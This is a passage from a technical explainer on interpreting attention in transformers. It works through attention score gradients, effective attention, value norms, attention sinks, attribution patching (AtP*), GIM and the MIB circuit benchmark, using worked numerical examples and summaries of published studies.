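So G is orthogonal to every change of this kind, whatever the target. In the example, the change is (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.3) and the weight gradients are (2, 2, −1, 1). Multiplying them entry by entry gives −0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 0.

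Both R and A ⊙ G include the weights as a factor, so they can differ between the two rows even though the output and G are the same. R is (0.30, 0.18, −0.48, 0) for the first row and (0.24, 0.12, −0.24, −0.12) for the second. Both sets of values are correct, because rows with the same output can respond differently when a token is removed. Masking the fourth token would raise the logit by about 0.17 in the second row but change nothing in the first, where its weight is zero.

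Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of A that has no effect on the output. Their **effective attention** subtracts from each row its projection onto the directions that leave the output unchanged, without requiring the result to sum to 1. Both rows in the example have the same effective attention, about (0.24, 0.35, −0.06, 0.17). It produces the same output, (1.1, 0.8), but its entries aren't shares, since one is negative and they sum to about 0.69. Its largest entry is for the second token, whereas the largest entry in both original rows is for the first.

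They compared the two measures in BERT on passages from Wikipedia. Raw and effective attention were identical for sequences of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell for longer sequences. Raw attention had a peak at [SEP], a marker that separates two passages of text, in the middle layers and a sharp peak on punctuation in the last layers. Effective attention had neither peak.

In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) object that negative weights are hard to interpret. Their alternative, "efficient attention", removes only the directions that preserve both the output and the sum of the row. For both rows in the example, it gives about (0.42, 0.22, 0.12, 0.25). Its entries can still be negative, although Naim and Asher claim to prove that they never are. With the same four values and the weights (0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02), efficient attention gives about (0.86,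 −0.06, −0.06, 0.25).

Brunner and colleagues considered restricting the projection this way but decided against it, because a restricted row can still contain a part that has no effect on the output, and because they thought the signs of effective attention might carry useful information. Neither version depends on a target, so neither can show whether a token supports "Rome" or "Paris".

### The length of the values

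A simpler way to correct for weights that have little effect is to account for the length of the vectors they multiply. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) write the head's contribution to the residual stream as a sum of terms a_ij f(x_j), where f(x_j) is token j's value vector multiplied by the output matrix. They measure each token's contribution by the length of its term, ‖a_ij f(x_j)‖.

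They applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The length of f(x_j) within a head typically varied by about 22% around its mean, and this variation offset the attention weights. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS] (a marker at the start of the input), and −0.25 for commas and full stops, but only −0.06 for all other tokens. BERT gives these special tokens and punctuation marks a lot of attention, but multiplies it by short vectors, so they contribute little.

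Common words also had short vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of f(x_j) was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between its rarity and its attention weight. In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths matched words to their translations more accurately than the weights did.

Clark and colleagues had found in 2019 that changing the large weights on [SEP] hardly affected BERT's predictions. They suggested that a head attends to [SEP] when it has nothing to contribute, which they called a "no-op". The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found explain how this can work. These vectors also mean that G should be small at [SEP], because G_ij = g_i · v_j can't exceed the length of g_i times the length of v_j.

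A large ‖a_ij f(x_j)‖ allows a large entry in A ⊙ G but does not guarantee one, because a long vector at right angles to g_i has no first-order effect on the target. Length is even less closely related to R. Since R_ij = a_ij g_i · (v_j − o_i), the distance between the value v_j and the head's output o_i limits the size of R_ij. A value of length 0 is usually some distance from the output, so R_ij need not be small there.

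Later work extended the norm-based approach beyond a single attention layer. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) describes versions that include the residual connections, normalisation steps and feed-forward networks. Its own method represents the whole transformer as one linear operation on the input, with the attention weights fixed at the values they took for that input. Projecting this operation onto one output token takes the target into account again and splits that token's logit into contributions from each input position.

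### Attention sinks

In the [SEP] pattern, the [SEP] token is an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention while contributing little content. In models that generate text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) counts a head as having a sink when the first token's average weight over 64 positions exceeds 0.3.

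The usual explanation of attention sinks starts from the softmax. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful, so it helps to put them on a token with a short value vector. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) tests this on a small task in which the head is needed only when a trigger token appears. At all positions without the trigger, a one-layer model with softmax attention put almost all of its weight on the first position. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, performed about as well with almost no weight there. This is good evidence that normalisation causes sinks on such a task, though a one-layer model is much simpler than a typical language model.

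Training itself may also favour sinks. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) argues that gradient descent through a softmax tends to concentrate the weights, and that sinks can follow from this. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), high attention on a sink shrinks its value vector, which encourages still more attention. These explanations of how sinks arise in training are compatible with the account of what sinks are useful for.

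Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value of exactly 0, and two other tokens share the rest:

| Token | a | G | A ⊙ G | R | Drop when masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | −0.072 | −0.72 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.115 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 0.04 | −1 | −0.04 | −0.043 | −0.045 |

Both G and A ⊙ G are 0 at the sink, which is correct in that its value adds nothing to the output. R is not 0, because masking the sink would multiply the other two weights by ten and raise the head's contribution to the logit from 0.08 to 0.8. A sink with no content can therefore have a large effect by taking weight from the other tokens, which keeps their contributions small. If those contributions cancel out, R is 0 at the sink too. The predicted change of 0.72 relies heavily on the assumption of linearity, since the output grows tenfold and later normalisation would probably absorb part of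 the increase.

This affects how to read a map of R. The entries in a row sum to 0, so a large positive entry needs negative entries to balance it. If all the other tokens have the same weight gradient, the negative amount is divided among them in proportion to their attention weights, and most of it goes to the sink. In the "Cherry tomato" example, Katz and Wolf report that the gradient for the final token's query points mostly towards the key of "tomato" and away from the key of the newline, which has the most attention. The newline's entry may only reflect that the extra weight for "tomato" has to be taken from other tokens, rather than anything about the newline itself.

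The gradient with respect to the sink's value, Σ_i a_ij g_i, can be large even when v_j is short, because many positions attend to the sink and the length of v_j does not appear in the sum. Chen and colleagues measured gradients of the training loss at the input to the attention layers in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and in smaller models they had trained themselves. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average of the next 31. In a one-billion-parameter model, the excess came mainly from the values and to a lesser extent from the keys. The key gradient is a sum of queries weighted by a column of R, so at least some entries in the sink's column were not negligible. The first token's query gradient was exactly 0, as it must be when the first row of R is 0.

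An attribution based on the size of such gradients could therefore rank the first token far above the rest, even though G there is close to 0. The gradient's size also depends on whether it is measured before or after normalisation. The models divide each vector by its overall size before the attention layer, and the backward pass shrinks the gradient by roughly the same factor. Sinks often have extremely large vectors in the residual stream, so their gradients are much smaller there than at the normalised vectors. Chen and colleagues argue that models learn these large vectors because they dampen the gradients. When they weakened the gradients to short value vectors during training, the first token's gradient in a 0.3-billion-parameter model fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The large vectors also shrank, but the attention sinks remained.

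### Comparing whole heads

The attention weights limit R within a row, but the two can be unrelated across heads. Katz and Wolf ran GPT-2 small on the "Cherry tomato" prompt and plotted the overall size (norm) of A and of R for each of its 144 heads. They found that many heads had a large A but only a few had a large R, and saw no apparent correlation between the two.

The formulas give little reason to expect the norms of A and R to be related. If the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, a row of A that covers n tokens has a norm between 1/√n, when the weights are equal, and 1, when all the weight is on one token. The norm of A therefore measures how concentrated the attention is. If a head sends all of its attention to a sink, its A has a norm close to the maximum even if the head has no effect on the answer. The norm of R, by contrast, scales with the error signals g_i.

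One prompt with one target can't establish how A and R are related in GPT-2 small, let alone in other models. Katz and Wolf judged the plot by eye and gave no correlation coefficient. They chose a prompt that already contains the answer, which makes the example easy to follow but unusual. A proper test would calculate the correlation over many prompts and targets and analyze heads that mostly attend to a sink separately, since they could hide a relationship among the other heads.

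## Where the gradient through the softmax vanishes

The score gradient R can be close to 0 for a token that the answer depends on. One cause is saturation, where the softmax is nearly flat. A small change in the token's score then hardly changes the weights, although a large decrease can shift almost all the weight to other tokens. For example, if a token has a weight of 0.98 and a gap of 1, its R is 0.98 · 0.02 · 1, or about 0.02, but masking the token would lower the target by 0.98.

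The other cause is redundancy. Edin, Christensen and colleagues give an example in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025, revised 2026). A row has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0, where the weight of 0 stands for a very small weight. If the target is the head's output, the first two tokens produce all of it, but R is 0 for both because their weight gradients equal the row's average. Masking one of them also changes nothing, because its weight moves to the other, while masking both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

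| | Saturated row | Redundant row |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Weight gradients | 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| R for a useful token | 0.02 | 0 |
| A ⊙ G for a useful token | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Drop from masking that token | 0.98 | 0 |
| Drop from masking every useful token | 0.98 | 1 |

In the saturated row, R badly understates the effect of masking a single token, and dividing it by 1 − a_ij corrects the error. In the redundant row there is no such error to correct, because masking either token alone really has no effect. Finding redundancy means considering tokens together. If F is linear in the head's output, the formula for masking one token extends to any set S:

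drop from masking S = a_S (G_S − M_S)

Here a_S is the set's total attention weight, G_S is its average weight gradient, and M_S is the average weight gradient of the remaining tokens. Both averages are weighted by attention. For the two useful tokens, the formula gives 1 · (1 − 0) = 1. The value for one set is easy to calculate, but a row of n tokens has 2ⁿ sets.

### Attribution patching and saturation

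Saturation matters most to researchers who use gradients to decide which components to test. Activation patching would need 2.7 billion forward passes to test every neuron of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · ∂F/∂(activation)

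Attribution patching (AtP) needs a forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass on the clean one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied where its estimate fails and proposed a corrected version, AtP*.

The estimated effect of patching key j is Σ_i R_ij Δs_ij, where Δs_ij is the resulting change in the score. Suppose the patch lowers the score in the saturated row by 4. The estimated drop in the target is 0.02 · 4, or about 0.08, but the weight falls from 0.98 to about 0.47, and the target drops by about 0.51. The estimate can also be too large. If the weight starts at 0.5 and the patch lowers the score by 8, the estimated drop is 2, but the target can't fall by more than 0.5.

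AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For a row i, the estimated effect becomes

Σ_k (a′_ik − a_ik) G_ik

where a′_ik are the new weights. To patch a query, the method combines the corrupted query with the clean keys, which gives the whole new row. A patched key changes one score in every row that attends to it. Recomputing every row separately for every key would take on the order of n³ operations per head for n tokens, but there is a shortcut. When only s_ij changes, the other weights in the row grow or shrink in proportion, so row i contributes (a′_ij − a_ij) times the gap. The new weight follows from the old one, because the logarithm of a_ij / (1 − a_ij) shifts by exactly Δs_ij. This brings the cost down to the order of n². In the example, the estimate is now −0.51, which is exact if the rest of the model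 is linear. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test on Pythia-12B, the task was to name the country of a city, which was Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the corrupted one. They patched every query, key, value and head output at every position, then compared the components' rankings by true effect and by estimated effect. Plain attribution patching ranked many influential components far too low. Many of these were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights substantially, as expected from saturation. Recomputing the softmax greatly reduced the number of these misses.

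They concentrated on underestimates because researchers can easily catch overestimates. An overestimated component is among the first to be tested with activation patching, which shows its true effect, while an underestimated one may never be tested. They compared only ranks, so the results don't show how accurate the estimated sizes were. On sentences about who gave a drink to whom, the ranking was notably worse when they measured the true effects by denoising instead of noising, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

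### Effects that cancel

Attribution patching can miss a component even when no softmax is saturated. This can happen when the component raises the target directly through the residual stream but lowers it indirectly through a later layer. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

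AtP* addresses this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to 0. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model in the example has 21 layers and the indirect effect runs through only one of them. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 19 gives 0.01. The result is 1.19 / 20, or about 0.06. This is still below the true effect, but it is six times the plain estimate, so the component ranks higher in the queue.

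GradDrop needs as many backward passes as the model has layers, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results. It greatly improved the ranks of the worst misses among neurons in Pythia-12B. To check that cancellation had caused these misses, Kramár and colleagues divided each component's direct effect by its total effect. For three of the worst misses, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third component had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused that miss, it must have been between different indirect routes.

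For attention components, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged effects over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. They therefore recommend full AtP* for a single pair of prompts, but only the softmax correction for attention components over a larger set. Even full AtP* missed a small minority of influential components. The researchers suggest patching random groups of the untested components to get a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the search missed.

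### Attention self-repair

AtP* does not help with redundancy. Patching the key of one useful token in the redundant row changes that token's weight, but the gap is 0, so the estimated effect is 0 too. Activation patching, the standard Kramár and colleagues used to judge AtP*, would also give 0.

Edin and colleagues consider this standard wrong for redundant components. Earlier studies had found that when researchers remove one component, later heads may compensate for it. The normalisation steps may also enlarge what remains. These effects are called self-repair. Edin and colleagues identified another source of self-repair inside a single row of attention, where lowering one score moves weight to tokens with similar content. They call this attention self-repair and compare it to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad, in which either of two shots would kill the prisoner, so stopping one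 soldier doesn't save him.

They prove that R becomes small in such a row. Their proof starts by writing R as a sum over pairs of tokens:

R_ij = a_ij Σ_k a_ik (G_ij − G_ik)

A pair contributes little if the other token has a small weight or if the two weight gradients are similar. Now choose a threshold ε and call a token significant if its weight is above ε. The proposition assumes that all the significant tokens in the row have the same weight gradient. The pairs of significant tokens then contribute nothing, and each remaining pair contains a weight of at most ε. For every significant token,

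|R_ij| ≤ ε a_ij Σ_k |G_ij − G_ik|

where the sum covers only the tokens that are not significant. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, weight gradients of 1, 1 and 0, and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.0098, which is also the exact value of R for the first two tokens. Masking both of them would lower the target by 0.98.

The assumption is weaker than requiring identical values, because two different values can have the same effect on the target. But a small ε doesn't guarantee a small R, because the bound grows with the number of insignificant tokens. Fifty tokens with weights of 0.01, for example, hold half of the attention in a row. R is guaranteed to be small only if the insignificant tokens have little total weight. The proposition also covers saturation, since a single significant token always satisfies the assumption. It explains why R vanishes in both cases but doesn't distinguish between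 them.

To count cases of redundancy, Edin and colleagues ranked attention weights by their entries in A ⊙ G and took the rows that contained any of the top 1%. They counted a row if at least two of its tokens had weights above 0.01 and the weight gradients of those tokens had a standard deviation below a tenth of their mean. Every input had such rows, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The models had 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the datasets averaged 78 to 1,184 tokens per input. Attention self-repair is therefore common, but these counts don't measure what share of attention it affects. For comparison, a model with 500 heads has 500,000 rows for a text of 1,000 tokens.

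They also removed the two largest scores in these rows, first separately and then together. In the language model Llama-3.2 1B, on a dataset of factual claims to verify, removing both consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects. This result was likely given how the rows were selected, because the algebra predicts it for any row whose important tokens have nearly equal weight gradients. But it does confirm that the prediction still holds after the nonlinear layers that follow the head.

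### Changing the backward pass

Edin and colleagues built Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to deal with these interactions. It leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three ways.

In its first change, GIM divides the scores by a temperature of 2 and takes the softmax again before computing the gradient. This flattens the weights, so 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The third token now counts for more in the row's average, so the first two tokens are further above that average, and their R rises from 0.0098 to about 0.042. In the rows with self-repair, the modified gradient matched the effect of removing both scores more closely than the ordinary gradient did. Edin and colleagues found this technique by trial, choosing the one that best approximated joint removal while giving faithful explanations.

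The size of this correction depends on details that have little to do with redundancy. If the third token is replaced with 200 tokens that have weights of 0.0001 and weight gradients of 0, the ordinary R is still 0.0098, and masking the two useful tokens still causes a drop of 0.98. But flattening gives the 200 tokens together well over half of the attention, and the modified R rises to about 0.12, three times its value in the shorter row. The modified gradient can therefore help rank tokens, but it doesn't give the size of a joint effect.

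GIM's second change is to treat the divisor in normalisation as a constant. Removing a component usually makes a vector smaller, so dividing the vector by its overall size enlarges everything else and hides part of the effect of removing it. Kramár and colleagues had tested freezing the divisor in a toy model that only normalises a vector. Freezing usually reduced the error if the patched vector pointed more than 60 degrees away from the original, but often increased it if the two were close. They concluded that freezing would generally be unhelpful for small components such as single heads. However, they were estimating the effect of patching one component, and GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing several.

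The third change stops gradient times input from double counting when two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied, as a query and a key are in an attention score. In a one-dimensional example from Edin and colleagues, with an input of 3, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5, the product is 12 · 15 = 180, but the input times its gradient is 360, twice as much. GIM therefore halves the gradient where queries multiply keys, where attention weights multiply values, and where gates multiply signals inside feed-forward networks. The attribution method AttnLRP uses the same rule. Edin and colleagues admit that halving is a crude correction, because a component may affect the query much more than the key.

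To see what each change contributes, they left them out one at a time and ranked the input tokens of texts to classify. Comprehensiveness here is the fall in the output as they replace the highest-ranked tokens, and sufficiency is the fall as they replace the lowest-ranked ones, so a lower sufficiency score is better. Averaging their results over five models and six datasets gives:

| Backward pass | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
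|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halved gradients | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Edin and colleagues conclude that each of GIM's changes contributes meaningfully. The evidence is strong for the halved gradients and good for the frozen normalisation, although Qwen-2.5 3B had higher comprehensiveness without freezing on five of the six datasets. The evidence is weak for the higher temperature, the only change aimed at attention self-repair, so GIM's success is poor evidence that self-repair was the main problem with ordinary gradients.

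### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Edin and colleagues designed GIM mainly to find circuits, which are sets of components and connections that carry out particular tasks within a model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits. Its four tasks are identifying who received something in a sentence, adding and subtracting, answering multiple-choice questions about colours, and answering school science questions. The models it covers range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

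A method gives every connection a score, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the highest-scoring ones. Everything outside the circuit takes its activations from a counterfactual prompt, usually one with a different answer. Let m be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the counterfactual one. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

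where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and −4 with everything replaced. A circuit with m = 2 then has a faithfulness of 6/8 = 0.75. If another circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer and reaches m = 8, its faithfulness is 12/8 = 1.5.

The benchmark combines the results for all sizes into two numbers. With C_k as the circuit that contains a proportion k of the connections,

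CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that favour the correct answer. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is lower for circuits that behave like the full model. A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. The benchmark estimates both integrals from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections.

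Edin and colleagues used GIM's backward pass within edge attribution patching, which applies attribution patching to the connections between components. On the public test set, the averages over 11 combinations of model and task were:

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| The same with integrated gradients over the inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| The same with GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

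GIM had the highest CPR in 10 of the 11 combinations. The exception was GPT-2 small on the task about who received something, where activation patching of every connection scored 2.30 and GIM scored 2.24. GIM's average of 2.13 means that its circuits favoured the correct answer far more strongly than the full model did, so GIM is very good at finding components that help with the answer. But on CMD, which Mueller and colleagues recommend for explaining everything the model does on a task, GIM was no better than integrated gradients and hardly better than ordinary gradients.

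Edin and colleagues put their CMD results in an appendix because they disagree with part of the metric. CMD ranks connections by the absolute value of their scores, so harmful connections that a method correctly identifies enter the circuit early. The circuit then performs worse than the model, and CMD rises. This objection is partly valid for small circuits, but the full model also contains those harmful connections, so a circuit meant to reproduce its behaviour eventually needs them.

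Other methods also improved on the benchmark's original baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the private test set. One entry averaged the scores of four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 small on the task about who received something. On multiple-choice questions it reached 1.19 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B, for which Edin and colleagues report 2.47 with GIM. Another entry discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the training data, and did particularly well on CMD. These comparisons with GIM are only approximate because the test sets differ. Even so, the two papers list identical CPR scores for their shared gradient baselines, so the baseline figures in one of them probably come from the other's test set.

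### Does a modified gradient still describe the model?

GIM's version of R is not a true derivative of the model's output, because it uses weights that the forward pass never computed, holds a divisor constant, and halves the gradients of products. It has to be justified by how well it predicts the effects of larger interventions, which is why the tests of joint removal and circuits matter so much.

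Edin and colleagues answer that the right gradient depends on the causal question. If an intervention would change several interacting scores, an explanation should estimate their joint effect, and otherwise it should estimate each score's effect alone. Suppose a prompt mentions France twice, and a head that attends to the country divides its attention between the two mentions. Testing whether the model's answer depends on the country requires the joint effect, since changing the country means changing both words. If the question is whether the second mention was necessary, we need its individual effect, which may correctly show that the mention was unnecessary.

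GIM has no method for choosing between joint and individual effects, and leaves this to future work. It acknowledges that it "naively assumed" that any change would affect all the interacting scores, and that this may be false for some inputs, models and interventions. A change in an early layer can reach a later head by so many routes that it is difficult to work out which scores it affects.

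## What the signal measures: use or desired correction

The causal meaning of R also depends on the choice of target. If the target is the logit of the model's own answer, R measures how sensitive that answer is to each attention score. If the target is a training loss, R shows how training would correct the scores to make a desired answer more likely, whether or not the model gave that answer.

### Logits and losses

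Language models usually train on the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_t, where p_t is the probability the model gives to the desired next token t. The loss is 0 when the model is certain of that token, and it grows without limit as p_t approaches 0. Its derivative with respect to the logit z_c of any token c is

∂L/∂z_c = p_c − y_c

where y_c is 1 for the desired token and 0 for all others. Write R[F] for the score gradient with F as the target. By the chain rule, the R for the loss combines the R matrices for the separate logits:

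R[L] = Σ_c (p_c − y_c) R[z_c]

Taking out the factor 1 − p_t gives

R[L] = −(1 − p_t) (R[z_t] − R̄)

where R̄ is the average of R[z_c] over all the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The loss therefore compares the desired token with its competitors, reverses the sign, and scales the result by the total probability of those competitors.

For example, suppose a head gives "Italy" a weight of 0.3, "France" 0.3 and "visited" 0.4, and the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.8 and "Paris" 0.2. The logit of "Rome" rises by 1 per unit of weight on "Italy", the logit of "Paris" rises by 1 per unit of weight on "France", and the other gradients of these logits with respect to the weights are 0.

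| Target | Italy | France | visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Rome" | 0.21 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Logit of "Paris" | −0.09 | 0.21 | −0.12 |
| Logit of "Rome" minus logit of "Paris" | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Loss with "Rome" as the desired answer | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Loss with "Paris" as the desired answer | 0.24 | −0.24 | 0 |

For either logit alone, "visited" has a negative entry, because raising its score would take weight from both countries. With a loss, its entry is 0, because raising its score lowers both logits equally and so doesn't affect the choice between them. This holds for any number of answers, since the values p_c − y_c always add up to 0.

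The loss for "Paris" produces entries four times as large as the loss for "Rome" because the model assigns "Paris" a quarter of the probability it assigns "Rome". The less likely answer therefore has the larger map. If the target is the probability p_t instead of the loss, R equals −p_t R[L], which is small when p_t is close to either 0 or 1.

### Confident predictions

If another part of the model raises the probability of "Rome" to 0.99, the entries for the "Rome" loss shrink from 0.06 to 0.003. The head's effect on the logits does not change, but someone comparing the two maps by size might conclude that the head had become 20 times less important.

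In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025), Yang, Luo and colleagues prove a general version of this. The length of the vector p − y always lies between 1 − p_t and √2(1 − p_t). If no later layer amplifies or weakens a signal beyond fixed limits, the size of the gradient at every activation also lies between two fixed multiples of 1 − p_t. The researchers also trained a version of the language model Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles with reinforcement learning, and found that the size of the gradient over all its parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − p_t. *GMTS* (2026) reports a similar pattern for entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. The size of the gradient of a token's log-probability grew roughly linearly with entropy when plotted on logarithmic scales.

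Neither study measured attention scores, but the upper limit also applies to R as long as the value vectors have limited length. A confident, correct prediction therefore makes R small throughout the model. The lower limit does not apply, because a saturated softmax row blocks the signal and keeps R close to 0 however badly the model predicts.

The factor 1 − p_t matters when R is averaged over prompts. Katz and Wolf rank heads by the size of R averaged over 25 examples of a task, using a loss as the target, so the examples with the least probable answers count most. Dividing each example's R by 1 − p_t would remove this factor. If the loss covers a single token, the factor is the same for every head and doesn't affect their ranking within one prompt. A loss over a whole text is harder to correct, because R then sums contributions from many predictions, each with its own factor, and the worst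 predictions dominate.

The reinforcement learning method that Yang and colleagues studied also multiplies each token's term by how much better or worse the whole response scored than other responses to the same question. If all else is equal, R therefore has opposite signs for the same token in a good response and in a bad one.

### One prompt with different desired answers

Katz and Wolf's test with "I like Italy and France. I visited the city of" shows this dependence in GPT-2 XL, which continues the prompt with "Florence". In head 8 of layer 30, the final token gives relatively high attention to both "Italy" and "France". With "Paris" as the target, gradient descent raises the score for "France" and lowers the score for "Italy". With "Rome" as the target, it would raise the score for "Italy" instead, although the attention weights are the same.

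If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the two maps would have opposite signs in every head, whatever the head did, because R̄ would then consist entirely of the other city's R. GPT-2 XL had other answers available, so the reversal was not guaranteed. Subtracting one loss from the other removes the other answers:

L_Rome − L_Paris = z_Paris − z_Rome

The difference between the two maps is therefore exactly the R for the difference between the two logits, with no factor for the model's confidence. In the head that Katz and Wolf show, this difference is negative at "Italy", so more attention to "Italy" would favour "Rome" over "Paris". This describes what the head can contribute, regardless of which answer anyone wants.

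Katz and Wolf interpret these examples as showing how gradient descent would repurpose the head. They write that such examples don't necessarily reveal what a head does, and they leave that question to future work. The examples don't establish that the head's function is to select a country. The "Paris" map concerns an answer that GPT-2 XL did not give. Its entry at "France" indicates that more attention to "France" would have made "Paris" more likely, but not that the head used "France" to produce "Florence".

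A map comes closer to measuring use when its target is the model's own answer. With "Florence" as the target, Katz and Wolf show the head with the largest R of all 1,200. Gradient descent would strengthen this head's connection to "Italy" and weaken its connection to "France", so the head was probably already helping with the answer through "Italy". But the map still describes a change that would make "Florence" more likely, and it covers only one prompt. Measuring how much the head contributed would require removing it.

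The corrections may also be concentrated in a few heads. Katz and Wolf gave the same prompt to OPT-350m, a smaller language model with 384 heads, and it answered "Rome". With "Paris" as the desired answer, the head with the largest R again favoured "France" over "Italy". The head with the eleventh-largest R looked almost blank on the same colour scale, and in the forward pass it attended only to the first token. They suggest that heads attend this way by default when their function is not active.

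### How corrections become attention weights

Training repeats such corrections many times, so a trained model's attention weights are partly their accumulated result. For example, a classifier might read four tokens, only one of which is informative. Its logit for the correct class is 8a − 2, where a is the attention weight on the informative token. All four weights start at 0.25, and gradient descent can move the scores freely.

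| Weight a | Probability of the correct class | R for the logit | R for the loss | Drop in the logit when the token is masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 1.50 | −0.75 | 2.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.881 | 2.00 | −0.24 | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.995 | 0.72 | −0.004 | 7.2 |

As training proceeds, the classifier relies increasingly on the informative token, while the R for the loss falls almost to 0. A tiny R for the loss can therefore mean that a head is irrelevant, or that it already works so well that training has little left to correct. The R for the logit distinguishes these cases better, though saturation eventually shrinks it too.

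In the feedback loop that Agarwal and colleagues describe, the values change along with the scores. Once all the tokens with noticeable weight are equally helpful, the score gradients vanish and the attention pattern stops changing. The values can keep changing, because their gradient, Σ_i a_ij g_i, doesn't involve a comparison with an average. Agarwal and colleagues describe the values as moving towards the queries that use them. More precisely, each value moves against the error signals of the positions that attend to it, which reduces their loss.

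If position i uses value j far more than any other position does, one such update reduces the loss at i by about η a_ij² ‖g_i‖², where η is the learning rate. For the same error signal, this reduction is 81 times as large with an attention weight of 0.9 as with a weight of 0.1. If several positions use the value and their error signals point in opposite directions, their contributions partly cancel and the update may help none of them much. Values can therefore come to specialise in a few positions with similar error signals.

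Agarwal and colleagues compare this process to expectation–maximisation, a method that alternates between assigning data points to clusters and moving each cluster's centre towards its points. The attention weights correspond to the assignments, and the values correspond to the centres. They present this as an analogy because they have no proof that each step must improve a common objective, as each step does in expectation–maximisation.

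A small simulation trained one attention head on five random input vectors with random labels from three classes. After about 100 updates, the attention had concentrated on a few positions per row and the loss had fallen. Since the labels had no systematic relation to the inputs, the head could only have memorised them. Sharply focused attention therefore does not prove that the chosen tokens carry information useful elsewhere.

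### The sticky Markov chain

Their larger simulation used a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The chain had eight symbols arranged in a circle. At each step it repeated the previous symbol with probability 0.3 and otherwise moved to another, with nearby ones more likely. The input at each position was a vector of 20 numbers representing the previous symbol, with random noise added. A single attention head with a causal mask had to predict the current symbol from all the inputs so far, in sequences of 2,000 symbols.

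Agarwal and colleagues trained the head for 1,000 steps in two ways. Standard gradient descent used a learning rate of 0.01 for every parameter. Their alternative, motivated by the analogy with expectation–maximisation, raised the rate to 0.1 for the value parameters only. The averages over five random starts were:

| | Faster values | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 1.970 | 2.058 |
| Final accuracy | 24.4% | 20.0% |
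| Entropy of the predictions | 1.998 | 2.077 |
| Steps to reach the standard method's final loss | 430 | 1,000 |

The head whose values were updated faster matched the standard method's final loss in less than half the steps. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that training can treat attention as nearly settled and benefit from refining the values more quickly. They also write that both methods approach the theoretical minimum entropy of 1.829.

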